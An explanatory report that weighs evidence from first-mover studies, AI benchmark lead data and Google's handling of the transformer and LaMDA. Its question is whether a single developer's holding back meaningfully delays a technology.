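# Inventors who lost the lead, and whether one AI lab can slow a technology by holding back

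## The question and the terms it needs

The transformer is the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and nearly every other large language model, the type of AI system that reads and writes text. Eight researchers at Google developed it in 2017 and published it in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Publishing it was not unusual, because technology companies often share new techniques to get feedback, attract talent and build a following (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). OpenAI, a far smaller organisation at the time, later built ChatGPT, which made the transformer famous.

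If Google had kept its design secret, chatbots might have arrived years later, or someone else might have found the same design within months. Any developer that holds back something dangerous faces the same uncertainty. An AI company that declines to release a model, or stops training new ones, makes a real sacrifice, and how much the world benefits depends heavily on how soon a rival builds an equivalent model.

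Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and that they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. They may be right, but the belief is also convenient for a company in the race, which is a good reason to check it against cases in which somebody did hold back.

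### Who leads, and when the capability arrives

Who ends up leading a field is a separate question from whether one actor's restraint changes when a capability arrives. People often treat evidence about the first, which is easy to find, as an answer to the second. They reason, for example, that because rivals overtook the inventor anyway, holding back would have been pointless.

An originator can lose its lead even if withholding its work would have delayed the technology for years. The originator is the person or organisation that first worked out a technique, whether or not it sold or published it. Suppose it publishes, and a rival overtakes it three years later. The rival may have managed this because it read the paper, and we still don't know how long it would have needed otherwise. It could have been four years or fifteen. Conversely, a company can be a secure leader by any ordinary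 standard and still have little power to delay a technology. If it stays in front for a decade, but a competitor working from its own ideas is always two weeks behind, withholding its work would cause a delay of about two weeks.

The effect of restraint on timing is the counterfactual delay, or how much later a capability arrives than it would have without the restraint. Nobody can observe this directly, since only one of the two histories takes place. It has to be estimated from what rivals already knew, whether they had the money and machines to act on it, and whether they were trying to.

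Even a short delay can be useful. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Within about five months the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, had a model with similar abilities. The researchers work for Anthropic and were assessing its decision, and the vulnerabilities may not all have been repaired, but the defenders did get some use out of the delay.

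### What it takes to build a large model

A large AI model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means setting these numbers. The developer feeds in text, the model guesses what comes next, and a procedure adjusts the numbers so that the next guess is slightly better. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years for that. Developers then refine the model for specific tasks, a stage called post-training. Improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according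 to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

Progress therefore draws on computing power, algorithms and data, plus people who know how to combine them. A rival can get the algorithm from a published paper but must still find the rest. Cottier (2022), in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, studied nine models similar to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Cottier found that access to computing power was a significant barrier to building these later models, while open-source tools sped the work up. Cottier uses "diffusion" for the spread of trained models, datasets, algorithms and code among different actors. Here it is more useful to apply the word to the spread of a *capability* from its first holder to other developers and users, because an algorithm can reach other developers in an afternoon while the capability takes much longer.

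After training a model, the developer decides who gets its weights, the parameters learned in training. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor use, refuse requests and withdraw the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Users can adapt such a model and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) explains, but they can also remove its guardrails, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used its GLM-5.3 model once the weights were public. The same article gives an example in favour of openness, in which Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used an earlier Z.ai model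 to investigate a break-in after guardrails on the leading American models blocked the work.

### How far behind the next developer is

The frontier is the set of most capable systems at a given time, including unreleased ones if anyone outside their developer knows about them. Follower lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the next developer reaching it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures something close to this. Raschka counts back from the day an open model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open one in early December 2026, came out on November 4, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score. By December 3, Raschka's figure for the same model was 93 days, because another 29 days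 had passed without a better open model. Both figures are correct, but this report uses "follower lag" to mean the first, which is how long the follower took to arrive.

The answer also depends on the capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier on this index by an average of four months since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for narrower skills, with six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Semafor reported that the UK's AI safety institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyber. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)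 had said only that the lag was less than a year.

All of these figures compare open models with closed ones, but the developer closest behind the leader may well be another closed laboratory. That makes them too long as estimates of follower lag. They also measure from public release, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could make the figures too short. Follower lag also differs from counterfactual delay, because a follower that learns from the leader's papers and products would take longer if the leader had withheld them.

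### How an originator loses a lead

A capability can get from its originator to a rival in at least six ways:

- Publication: Google printed the design of the transformer, and OpenAI used it.
- Staff leaving: Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, announced a move from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in June 2026, taking along what Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) describes as judgment about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments.
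- Copying of a released product: a rival with ordinary customer access to a model can collect its answers and train a cheaper model on them, a technique known as distillation.
- Theft: the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the American atomic bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945.
- Independent rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same thing without learning it from the first: Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.
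- The demonstration effect, in which rivals invest in an approach because someone has shown that it works: publicity about what GPT-3 could do accelerated the development of similar models, Cottier found.

Several of these usually operate at once. The demonstration effect is the hardest to prevent, because a rival only needs to hear that the technology is possible, even without documents, defectors or access.

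### Four ways of holding back

Not publishing a method keeps it from people who would have learned it from the paper. It doesn't stop people who are already working towards the same method, and it stops being effective once a departing employee explains the method to a new employer. It also requires the inventors to recognise the method's importance. The transformer's inventors experimented for five months and wrote up the results without realising how significant the discovery was, according to Advisor Perspectives, so it is hard to see who at Google would have argued against publishing in 2017, or on what grounds.

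Where the finders do know, keeping the method secret can allow time for repairs. Anthropic and OpenAI came across the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and said in a joint statement of December 5, 2026, that they were not publishing their methods. Meanwhile, they are moving their own systems to newer standards that do not share the weaknesses, and plan to finish by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. Neither company seems to expect the secret to last. They note in the statement that American laboratories are not the only ones, and the two companies had already found the weaknesses separately. The announcement also has a drawback, because everyone who reads it now knows that there is something to find.

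Not releasing a product keeps the capability itself from users, including malicious ones, and from rivals who would copy the product's outputs. Limited release is a milder form, in which the developer gives a model only to selected users or releases it in stages. Neither stops research by the developer or by rivals with their own programmes. The developer's staff can still use the model internally, perhaps to build the next one, so the frontier may keep advancing out of public view.

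Pausing development directly affects the frontier if the developer that pauses is at the frontier. If the developer in fourth place stops training, the next capability will probably appear just as soon. A pause by the leader delays its own next system, but other developers can continue, and they can still use everything the leader has already published or sold.

Some companies have promised to pause under certain conditions. A responsible scaling policy is a company's published set of rules linking the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it must have in place. Anthropic released the first version of its policy, the RSP, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels. No law enforces the RSP, which Anthropic (2026) calls a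 "voluntary framework".

The company now doubts that such a promise makes sense for a single developer. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which does not make it wrong. But the argument depends on quantities that one can try to measure, such as the size of the developer's lead and the length of the pause. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still lead when it resumes, but Anthropic's worry is serious if the nearest rival is only three weeks behind.

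Never starting is the most thorough kind of restraint. It removes an entrant from the field, along with everything others would have gained from it, including its papers, its trained staff and proof that the idea works. It cannot stop anyone else who has the same ingredients. It also rules out the kind of head start that Anthropic gave defenders, because a developer who never builds the technology cannot lend it to the people who must guard against it. This restraint is hard to study because projects that nobody began leave few records, so the known cases tend to involve restraint that came late, after somebody had found something worth hiding.

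### What to measure in each case

Four measurements make it possible to compare cases as different as nuclear fission and chatbots. The first is follower lag, which gives a first estimate of how much time restraint could have gained. The second is the number of capable rivals, which matters because unilateral restraint, in which one actor withholds, delays or stops something, leaves the others free to continue. An actor with a single rival might be able to negotiate an agreement, but if there are ten, the date the technology arrives depends on whichever of them is fastest and least worried. The third is the route of spread, which shows what kind of restraint could have made a difference. Suppressing a paper, for example, does little if a rival can hire its author. The fourth is what people did with the time gained. A three-month delay is worth something if defenders use it to repair software,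 but if everybody simply waits, it may only postpone the harm, along with any good the technology would have done.

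## How often inventors keep the lead

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often inventors get overtaken, because people retell stories of inventors who lost everything and forget those who kept their market or failed so early that hardly anyone noticed. A fairer method is to start from a list of products and look up who was first in each. Marketing researchers have done this for decades because companies want to know whether it pays to be first.

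### First to invent, first to build, first to sell

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. Where they could, they relied on articles and books written while each market was young, because people later tend to remember the most successful company as the first. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine *Financial World* described Howard Johnson's as a pioneer of restaurant franchising and the sector's most fabulous success, but most people today would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's.

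The study distinguishes between inventors, product pioneers and market pioneers. An inventor develops patents or important technologies for a new category, and a category can have several. The product pioneer is the first firm to develop a working model, and the market pioneer is the first to sell one. Many firms count as inventors of the mainframe computer because of research they did during the Second World War. The University of Pennsylvania built the first working machine, ENIAC, and Remington-Rand made the first sale, to the US Census Bureau in 1951. IBM entered the market in 1953 and dominated it by 1955.

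An originator in this report is closest to an inventor or product pioneer, while the study's main results are about market pioneers. The difference is small, because in roughly four out of five categories with full data, the firm that built the first working model also made the first sale.

Golder and Tellis identified the market pioneer in 36 categories. In 17 of them (47%), the pioneer had failed, meaning its original brand was no longer sold in that category. The pioneers' mean market share in 1990 was 10%, with failed brands counted as zero. Only four pioneers (11%) still led: Crisco in vegetable shortening, Coca-Cola in cola, Bell in telephones and RCA in colour television. Bell Labs had built the first colour set in 1929, before RCA, so at most three of the 36 leaders had also built the first working model. In categories that began after the war, the median pioneer led for five years.

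The firms that did well had usually entered the market after the pioneer. Golder and Tellis define an early leader as the firm with the largest share when a market first grows quickly. Only 8% of early leaders failed, their mean market share was 28%, and 53% still led. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in the post-war categories. Golder and Tellis credit the early leaders' success to spotting an opportunity and committing large resources to it.

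Those 13 years measure the time until the arrival of the firm that went on to lead the growing market, not the time until the first competitor, which may have been much shorter. 3M began selling copying machines in 1950 and Xerox entered in 1959, but by then *Business Week* counted about 30 manufacturers of such machines. If 3M had kept its copier off the market, another company would probably have started selling one before 1959.

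### Why surveys had flattered the pioneers

Earlier research had put pioneers' average market share at 29%. Much of it used the PIMS (Profit Impact of Market Strategy) database, in which businesses reported on themselves. Businesses that had closed could not report, so the failures were missing. Of the surviving businesses, 52% described themselves as "one of the pioneers" in their market, and sometimes several competitors in the same category did so.

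When Golder and Tellis dropped the failed pioneers from their data, the mean share rose from 10% to 19%, which closes about half the gap with the surveys. They suspect most of the rest comes from successful latecomers who remember themselves as pioneers. The early leaders had a mean share of 28%, almost exactly what the surveys had reported for "pioneers".

A weakness of Golder and Tellis's method is that someone has to decide where one market ends and the next begins. Lieberman and Montgomery, in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, object to treating Xerox as a follower because they think it pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. Reclassifying Xerox would raise the share of pioneers still leading to only 14%, from four companies to five, so the finding that few pioneers keep the lead would survive. But a critic could make similar changes elsewhere. Golder and Tellis reply that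 with narrow enough categories every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and then no evidence could count against the theory that pioneers keep the lead. The same difficulty arises in AI, where the pioneer might be Google if the product is the transformer, or OpenAI if it is the popular chatbot.

Another concern is that Golder and Tellis did not pick their categories at random. Their choices leaned against their own conclusion, though, since they took one group from a list of brands that had stayed on top for 60 years and another from markets with famous pioneers. Even among the famous pioneers, only two of seven still led. The categories are mostly consumer goods, which people choose somewhat differently from language models. The failure rate was 67% for durable goods and 28% for the rest. Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durables, and if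 they are right, a pioneer in AI should expect a failure rate closer to 67%.

### Pioneers in industrial markets

Results for industrial goods, which businesses sell to other businesses, are more favorable to pioneers. *Is the First to Market the First to Fail?* (Robinson and Min, 2002) compared 167 pioneers with 267 early followers. Ten years after entry, 66% of the pioneers had survived, against 48% of the followers. Robinson and Min argue that the benefit of a pioneer's time alone in the market usually outweighs the risk of going first.

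This does not directly contradict the earlier study. Ten years is much shorter than the record of a chewing gum launched in 1871, and more firms will survive a shorter period. Robinson and Min also compare pioneers with followers, most of whom struggle too. A pioneer can have better odds than any single follower and still lose the market to one of them, because there are many followers and only one has to succeed.

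The advantage also seems to depend on how new the product is. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, a dissertation supervised by Robinson, divided industrial markets into incremental innovations and really new products. In the incremental markets, 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than 298 early followers. In the really new ones, 55 pioneers did no better than 101 early followers. The dissertation suggests this is because nobody yet knows what customers want from a really new product, or whether the technology can deliver it, and the pioneer has to find out at its own expense. With only 55 pioneers, the study could have missed a modest advantage. Still, a large language model in 2020 was surely closer to a really new product than to an incremental innovation.

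None of these studies measured who had the best technology. Market share depends on price, brand and distribution as well as engineering, and a firm with loyal customers can survive for decades selling an inferior product. The studies also mostly leave out profit. A pioneer that sold its business to a larger company after five good years may have done what it intended. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study by Boulding and Christen (2003), again based on PIMS, in which pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable afterwards.

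### EMI and the CT scanner

The British company EMI had much more technical than commercial success with the CT scanner. EMI was best known for its records, but it also had a strong electronics laboratory, where the engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the scanner in the late 1960s. The machine sends X-rays through the body from many angles and uses a computer to reconstruct a cross-section. Doctors scanned the first patient in 1971, and EMI brought the machine to the United States in 1973.

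By 1978 Technicare, an American maker of medical equipment, had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1979. That year, losses on scanners drove EMI into a takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric for very little.

The economist David Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, used EMI to explain why inventors so often fail to profit. Teece argued that the outcome depends first on how easily others can copy the invention. If strong patents or secrecy prevent copying, the inventor has time to build whatever else the business needs. If copying is fairly easy, the profits tend to go to whoever already has the factories, sales channels, service staff and other "complementary assets" needed to make money from the invention.

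CT scanners were far more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so buyers needed training, support and quick repairs. EMI had no organisation in America to provide these, and was slow to see how much they mattered. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced hospital equipment. They had to learn how to build a scanner, but this proved easier than building a hospital business from nothing. Teece suggests that EMI could have looked for a partner such as Siemens, which had the assets EMI lacked.

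In AI, the assets that matter most are computing power, capital, data and access to customers. Teece's argument suggests that a small laboratory with a brilliant idea is in a weak position once others understand the idea, while a large company that falls behind has the means to catch up, as Google later did. It also suggests that a company loses more by holding back if its advantage is mainly know-how, which loses value as rivals catch up. A company with its own data centres and a billion users will still have them after waiting six months.

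The physicist Allan Cormack, who shared the prize with Hounsfield, had published a mathematical method for this kind of reconstruction in 1963 and 1964, but hardly anyone responded. Rivals came after EMI had a working machine that hospitals wanted to buy. If EMI had kept the scanner in its laboratory, the published mathematics might have gone unused for several more years, although computers were getting cheaper and someone would presumably have tried. We can therefore infer little from EMI's poor business record about how much it brought the technology forward.

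### How soon rivals find out

In a study published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to measure how quickly rivals got the information they needed to copy a new product or process. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop one within about 12 to 18 months. The details of how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

Competitors who learn how something works still have to build it. Lieberman and Montgomery report an earlier Mansfield study, from 1981, in which competitors had duplicated 60% of patented innovations within four years of their introduction. Copying cost about 65% of what the pioneer had spent. Lieberman and Montgomery add that know-how can escape through informal technical talk, plant tours and taking a product apart, as well as through published papers and departing staff.

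In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) estimated how fast knowledge spreads from how old work typically was when others cited it. Between firms, the most common lag averaged 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. They think journals may spread information faster than the patent system does, though they allow for other explanations. A citation can come long after the reader first heard of the work, so these figures probably overstate how long rivals took to find out.

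Together, the studies suggest that secrecy protected an ordinary American manufacturer for about a year, and that the difficulty of copying often protected it for longer. A firm that deliberately withholds a product might keep its lead longer, because nobody can buy the product and take it apart. But Mansfield found that development decisions leaked too, and such news can be enough to set off the demonstration effect. An AI lab may hide how its next system works and still reveal roughly what it is trying to build through its hiring and chip orders.

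### How long AI models stay on top

Changes of leader in AI can be dated to the day, at least among released models. Epoch AI recorded each model that scored higher than every earlier one on its Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the lead, and they typically kept it for about seven weeks. The table gives the six longest leads. Its last column is calculated from the release dates.

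| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 14, 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 12, 2024 | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 20, 2024 | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
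| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 10, 2025 | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

Three of these six leads ended because OpenAI released a better model of its own, so a model's time in first place is a poor measure of its maker's lead. OpenAI held first place continuously from the release of o1-mini in September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, 194 days that the table splits in two.

When a rival's model ends a lead, the number of days the leading model spent at the top is the follower lag on this index. For example, another company took 352 days to release a better model than GPT-4. If the maker's own newer model ends the lead, that number is only a minimum. No rival passed o1-mini during its 96 days at the top, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed it by day 194, so the lag was between 96 and 194 days. Likewise, the lag behind GPT-5 was at least 61 days, and at most 103 because Google's Gemini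 3 Pro scored higher in November 2025.

GPT-4 may have led for so long because the field was young and few companies had the money and chips to compete. Its lead could also stand out partly because the public index does not score models from before 2023. Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that earlier models led for as long, but bases this on provisional scores with a wide margin of error.

Many of the later leads rest on small differences in score. Epoch AI counts a change of leader whenever a model beats the top score, even if the difference is well within the margin of error, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant increases. It also recalculates old scores as it adds new benchmarks. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by a single point, 161 to 160.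 In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro leads again, 161.3 to 161.0. The margin of error on each score is about eleven points wide, so this is better described as a tie.

The top of the table has since become more crowded. In the standings that Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points. GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166. Three companies were within three points of one another. In November, the leaders were two new models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The same two companies had shared first place a month earlier.

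Which lab leads also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported shortly after Astra's release that it had set a record in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. If OpenAI had withheld Astra at that point, the public would have lost the best available model for mathematics but would still have had a better one for programming.

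### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between closed and open-weight models is longer and easier to measure. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. This produced the four-month average lag given earlier. The test is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of simulated recalculations of the scores. If an open model must have the higher score outright, the gap grows to six months.

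The equivalent figure for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. A change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind, especially as one average covers almost three years and the other only five months. Raschka uses a different index and shows how much the gap varies between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December 2026, was 175 days behind when it was released on December 1. Nothing in this series suggests that the gap is steadily closing or widening.

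Cyber capabilities may be an exception. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models trail closed ones there by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. On Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, which put it between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

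Public benchmarks probably understate how far behind open models are. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on both kinds of test and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because testers often use outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host can make an open model perform below its ability.

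The lags are longer between countries than between companies. Every model that has led the ECI since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A restraint on every American developer would therefore have left more time before a rival caught up than a restraint on a single company, whose nearest rival was often another American company a few weeks behind.

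All of these rankings depend on what developers choose to release, and when. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, 2026, and to everyone else on October 13, so even a released model can have two plausible dates. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If a company finishes a model in January and withholds it until June, and a rival releases an equal one in May, the index will show the rival as first. The public record is therefore least reliable when a developer held back, and understanding those cases requires the history of particular models and the people who made decisions about them.

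## The transformer at Google, 2017 to 2026

By 2020 Google had a working chatbot, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The chatbot was a transformer, a design Google had already published. Google never let the public use it, so no ranking of released models could have included it.

### What the 2017 paper introduced

In 2017 the usual tool for processing text was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It can't process the tenth word until it has processed the ninth, so extra chips do little to speed up training on any one sentence. Many of these networks also used attention, a technique for working out which other words matter most to the current one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed a network that used attention without recurrence.

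Advisor Perspectives illustrates attention with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and from that list it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. To interpret the word "it", the network compares the query for "it" with the key of every word in the sentence, which gives each word a score. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the values. In a well-trained network, "animal" should get a large weight. If the sentence ends with "too wide", "street" should get it instead. For all the words at once, the calculation is:

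Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the words. Softmax turns scores into weights, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that the network almost stops learning. Each layer runs eight of these calculations in parallel, so each can pick up different relationships between words.

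During training, a transformer can predict every word of a passage at once, because the developer already has the whole text, as long as each prediction uses only the words before it. When it answers a user, it still generates one word at a time. A transformer also connects distant words directly, whereas a recurrent network has to pass the information through every step in between.

The transformer also needs less computation for short texts. With n words, each represented by d numbers, the computation in one layer grows with n²d for a transformer and with nd² for a recurrent network. The paper's smaller model used 512 numbers per word, so a 50-word sentence needed about a tenth of the computation a recurrent network would. Beyond 512 words the recurrent network needs less, but it still has to process the words in order.

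The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) trained for three and a half days on eight chips and set a record for translating English into German. A rival could have repeated the experiment that year for very little money. The design kept working as developers added more chips, and the biggest training runs of 2025 used more than four million times as much computation as the 2017 model.

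### From the paper to ChatGPT

OpenAI published its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after the transformer paper. The model was a transformer trained to predict the next word in a large body of text and then adapted to particular tasks. Google followed in October with BERT, which learned by filling in missing words and was better at interpreting text than at writing it. Advisor Perspectives says the transformer was in "relative hibernation" at Google for years. That may be fair for products but not for research, since BERT came out only four months after GPT.

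Meanwhile a Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, had started a chatbot as a side project. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* tells its history, largely from accounts of current and former employees. Google described the chatbot, Meena, in a research paper in 2020, but refused the team's request for even a limited release. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left Google late that year. Google considered releasing a version in May 2022 and again decided against it.

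ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had more than a million users within five days. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023, and released it in March.

It is harder to say when Google lost its technical lead. Mustafa Suleyman, who was at Google while it was developing LaMDA and later ran AI at Microsoft, has called LaMDA "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’*. But he was among those who wanted to launch it, and outsiders never had the chance to compare the two. If he is right, Google lost the public's attention while its technology was still about as good as anyone's, and fell clearly behind only when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

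### Why Google fell behind

Google's publication of the transformer paper explains how OpenAI was able to start building on the transformer, but not why Google failed to use its own invention first. Google had the same paper and employed most of the people who wrote it.

Secrecy might not have protected the idea for long, because other researchers were also trying to escape word-by-word processing. Vaswani and colleagues compare their model with ByteNet and ConvS2S, which already processed all positions in parallel by a different method. The best ConvS2S system scored 26.4 on the English-to-German test, against 28.4 for the transformer. With rivals that close, someone else might have found an equally good design within a year or two. On the other hand, colleagues at Google often met the idea with incredulity, and Llion Jones, one of the inventors, recalls that removing the recurrence "sounded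 mad". Such doubts among experts can leave an idea unexplored for a while, even when all its ingredients have been published.

Google eventually became more secretive. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. His department had published nearly 500 studies since 2019.

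The inventors' departures also came too late to explain much of Google's lost lead. All eight had left or announced that they were leaving by July 2023, and most founded their own companies. Only Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI, and he joined in 2021, after it had built GPT-3. Shazeer and De Freitas left partly because of Google's caution, since the company would not release their chatbot. Losing them set Google back further, because they were two of the people best placed to build an answer to ChatGPT.

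Google's size and bureaucracy are better supported explanations. Former Google scientists and engineers told Advisor Perspectives that ideas had to pass through several layers of management. Illia Polosukhin, another of the transformer's inventors, said that Google "doesn't move" unless an idea could become a billion-dollar business. One estimate put Google's AI staff at 7,133 in 2023, compared with about 150 researchers at OpenAI. Slowness can explain why the transformer took so long to reach Google's translation service. It is a weaker explanation for the decision not to launch LaMDA, because the team already had a working prototype and management considered their request to launch it before refusing.

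Google's search business gave management a reason not to release a chatbot. Search ads brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2022, and a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links. OpenAI had no such business to protect. So far, the fear has proved exaggerated. The antitrust ruling *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) cites a Google executive's testimony that US search queries rose by 1.5% to 2% after the company began putting AI summaries above its results. The court also found that no rival had taken search market share. But nobody at Google could have known this in 2021, and a summary on Google's own search page threatens the business less than a separate chatbot does.

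### How far safety kept LaMDA back

Google's management rejected a limited release of the chatbot Meena on the grounds that it did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who worked on it. Google had announced those principles in 2018, before anyone asked to release Meena, so it did not invent them as an excuse. There was also a precedent for caution, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Software based on LaMDA had faults too, such as recommending restaurants that did not exist.

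But employees also told Fox Business that executives worried a public demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its advertising. Suleyman remembers about half of the people at Google as "brutal skeptics" who said the chatbot would never be safe, would always make things up, and would undermine search. Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later fired, says the company dropped the release planned for May 2022 after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient began causing internal controversy. His account suggests that Google feared embarrassment more than harm, although he is not a neutral witness.

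These motives are hard to separate, because a chatbot that praises Hitler both hurts people and embarrasses the company that made it. Google's behaviour after ChatGPT's release is more informative. As the company hurried to release products, its AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, told product reviewers that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need to score 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google also created a fast track for reviews, and said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about the technology. Chatbots still made things up, and Google's February preview of Bard contained factual errors, so the main change was that Google now had more to lose by waiting.

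Even a company that cared only about safety might have relaxed its rules at this point, because keeping one chatbot from the public protects fewer people once a similar one is available to everybody. But this does not seem to have been Google's main argument, since Gennai's stated reason was the pace of releases and the company's was excitement. Probably many of the people who raised safety objections were sincere, and Google acted on those objections for as long as doing so also protected its reputation and revenue. There is no good way to measure how much each motive mattered.

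### What the decision delayed

ChatGPT came out less than three years after Google described Meena in 2020, 18 months after the LaMDA demonstration, and six months after the release that Google cancelled in May 2022. Google's caution kept such a chatbot from the public for at most one of these periods, depending on when the technology was ready. The shorter periods are more plausible, because Meena was an earlier and smaller system and Google maintains that a research prototype is far from a product that is safe for daily use.

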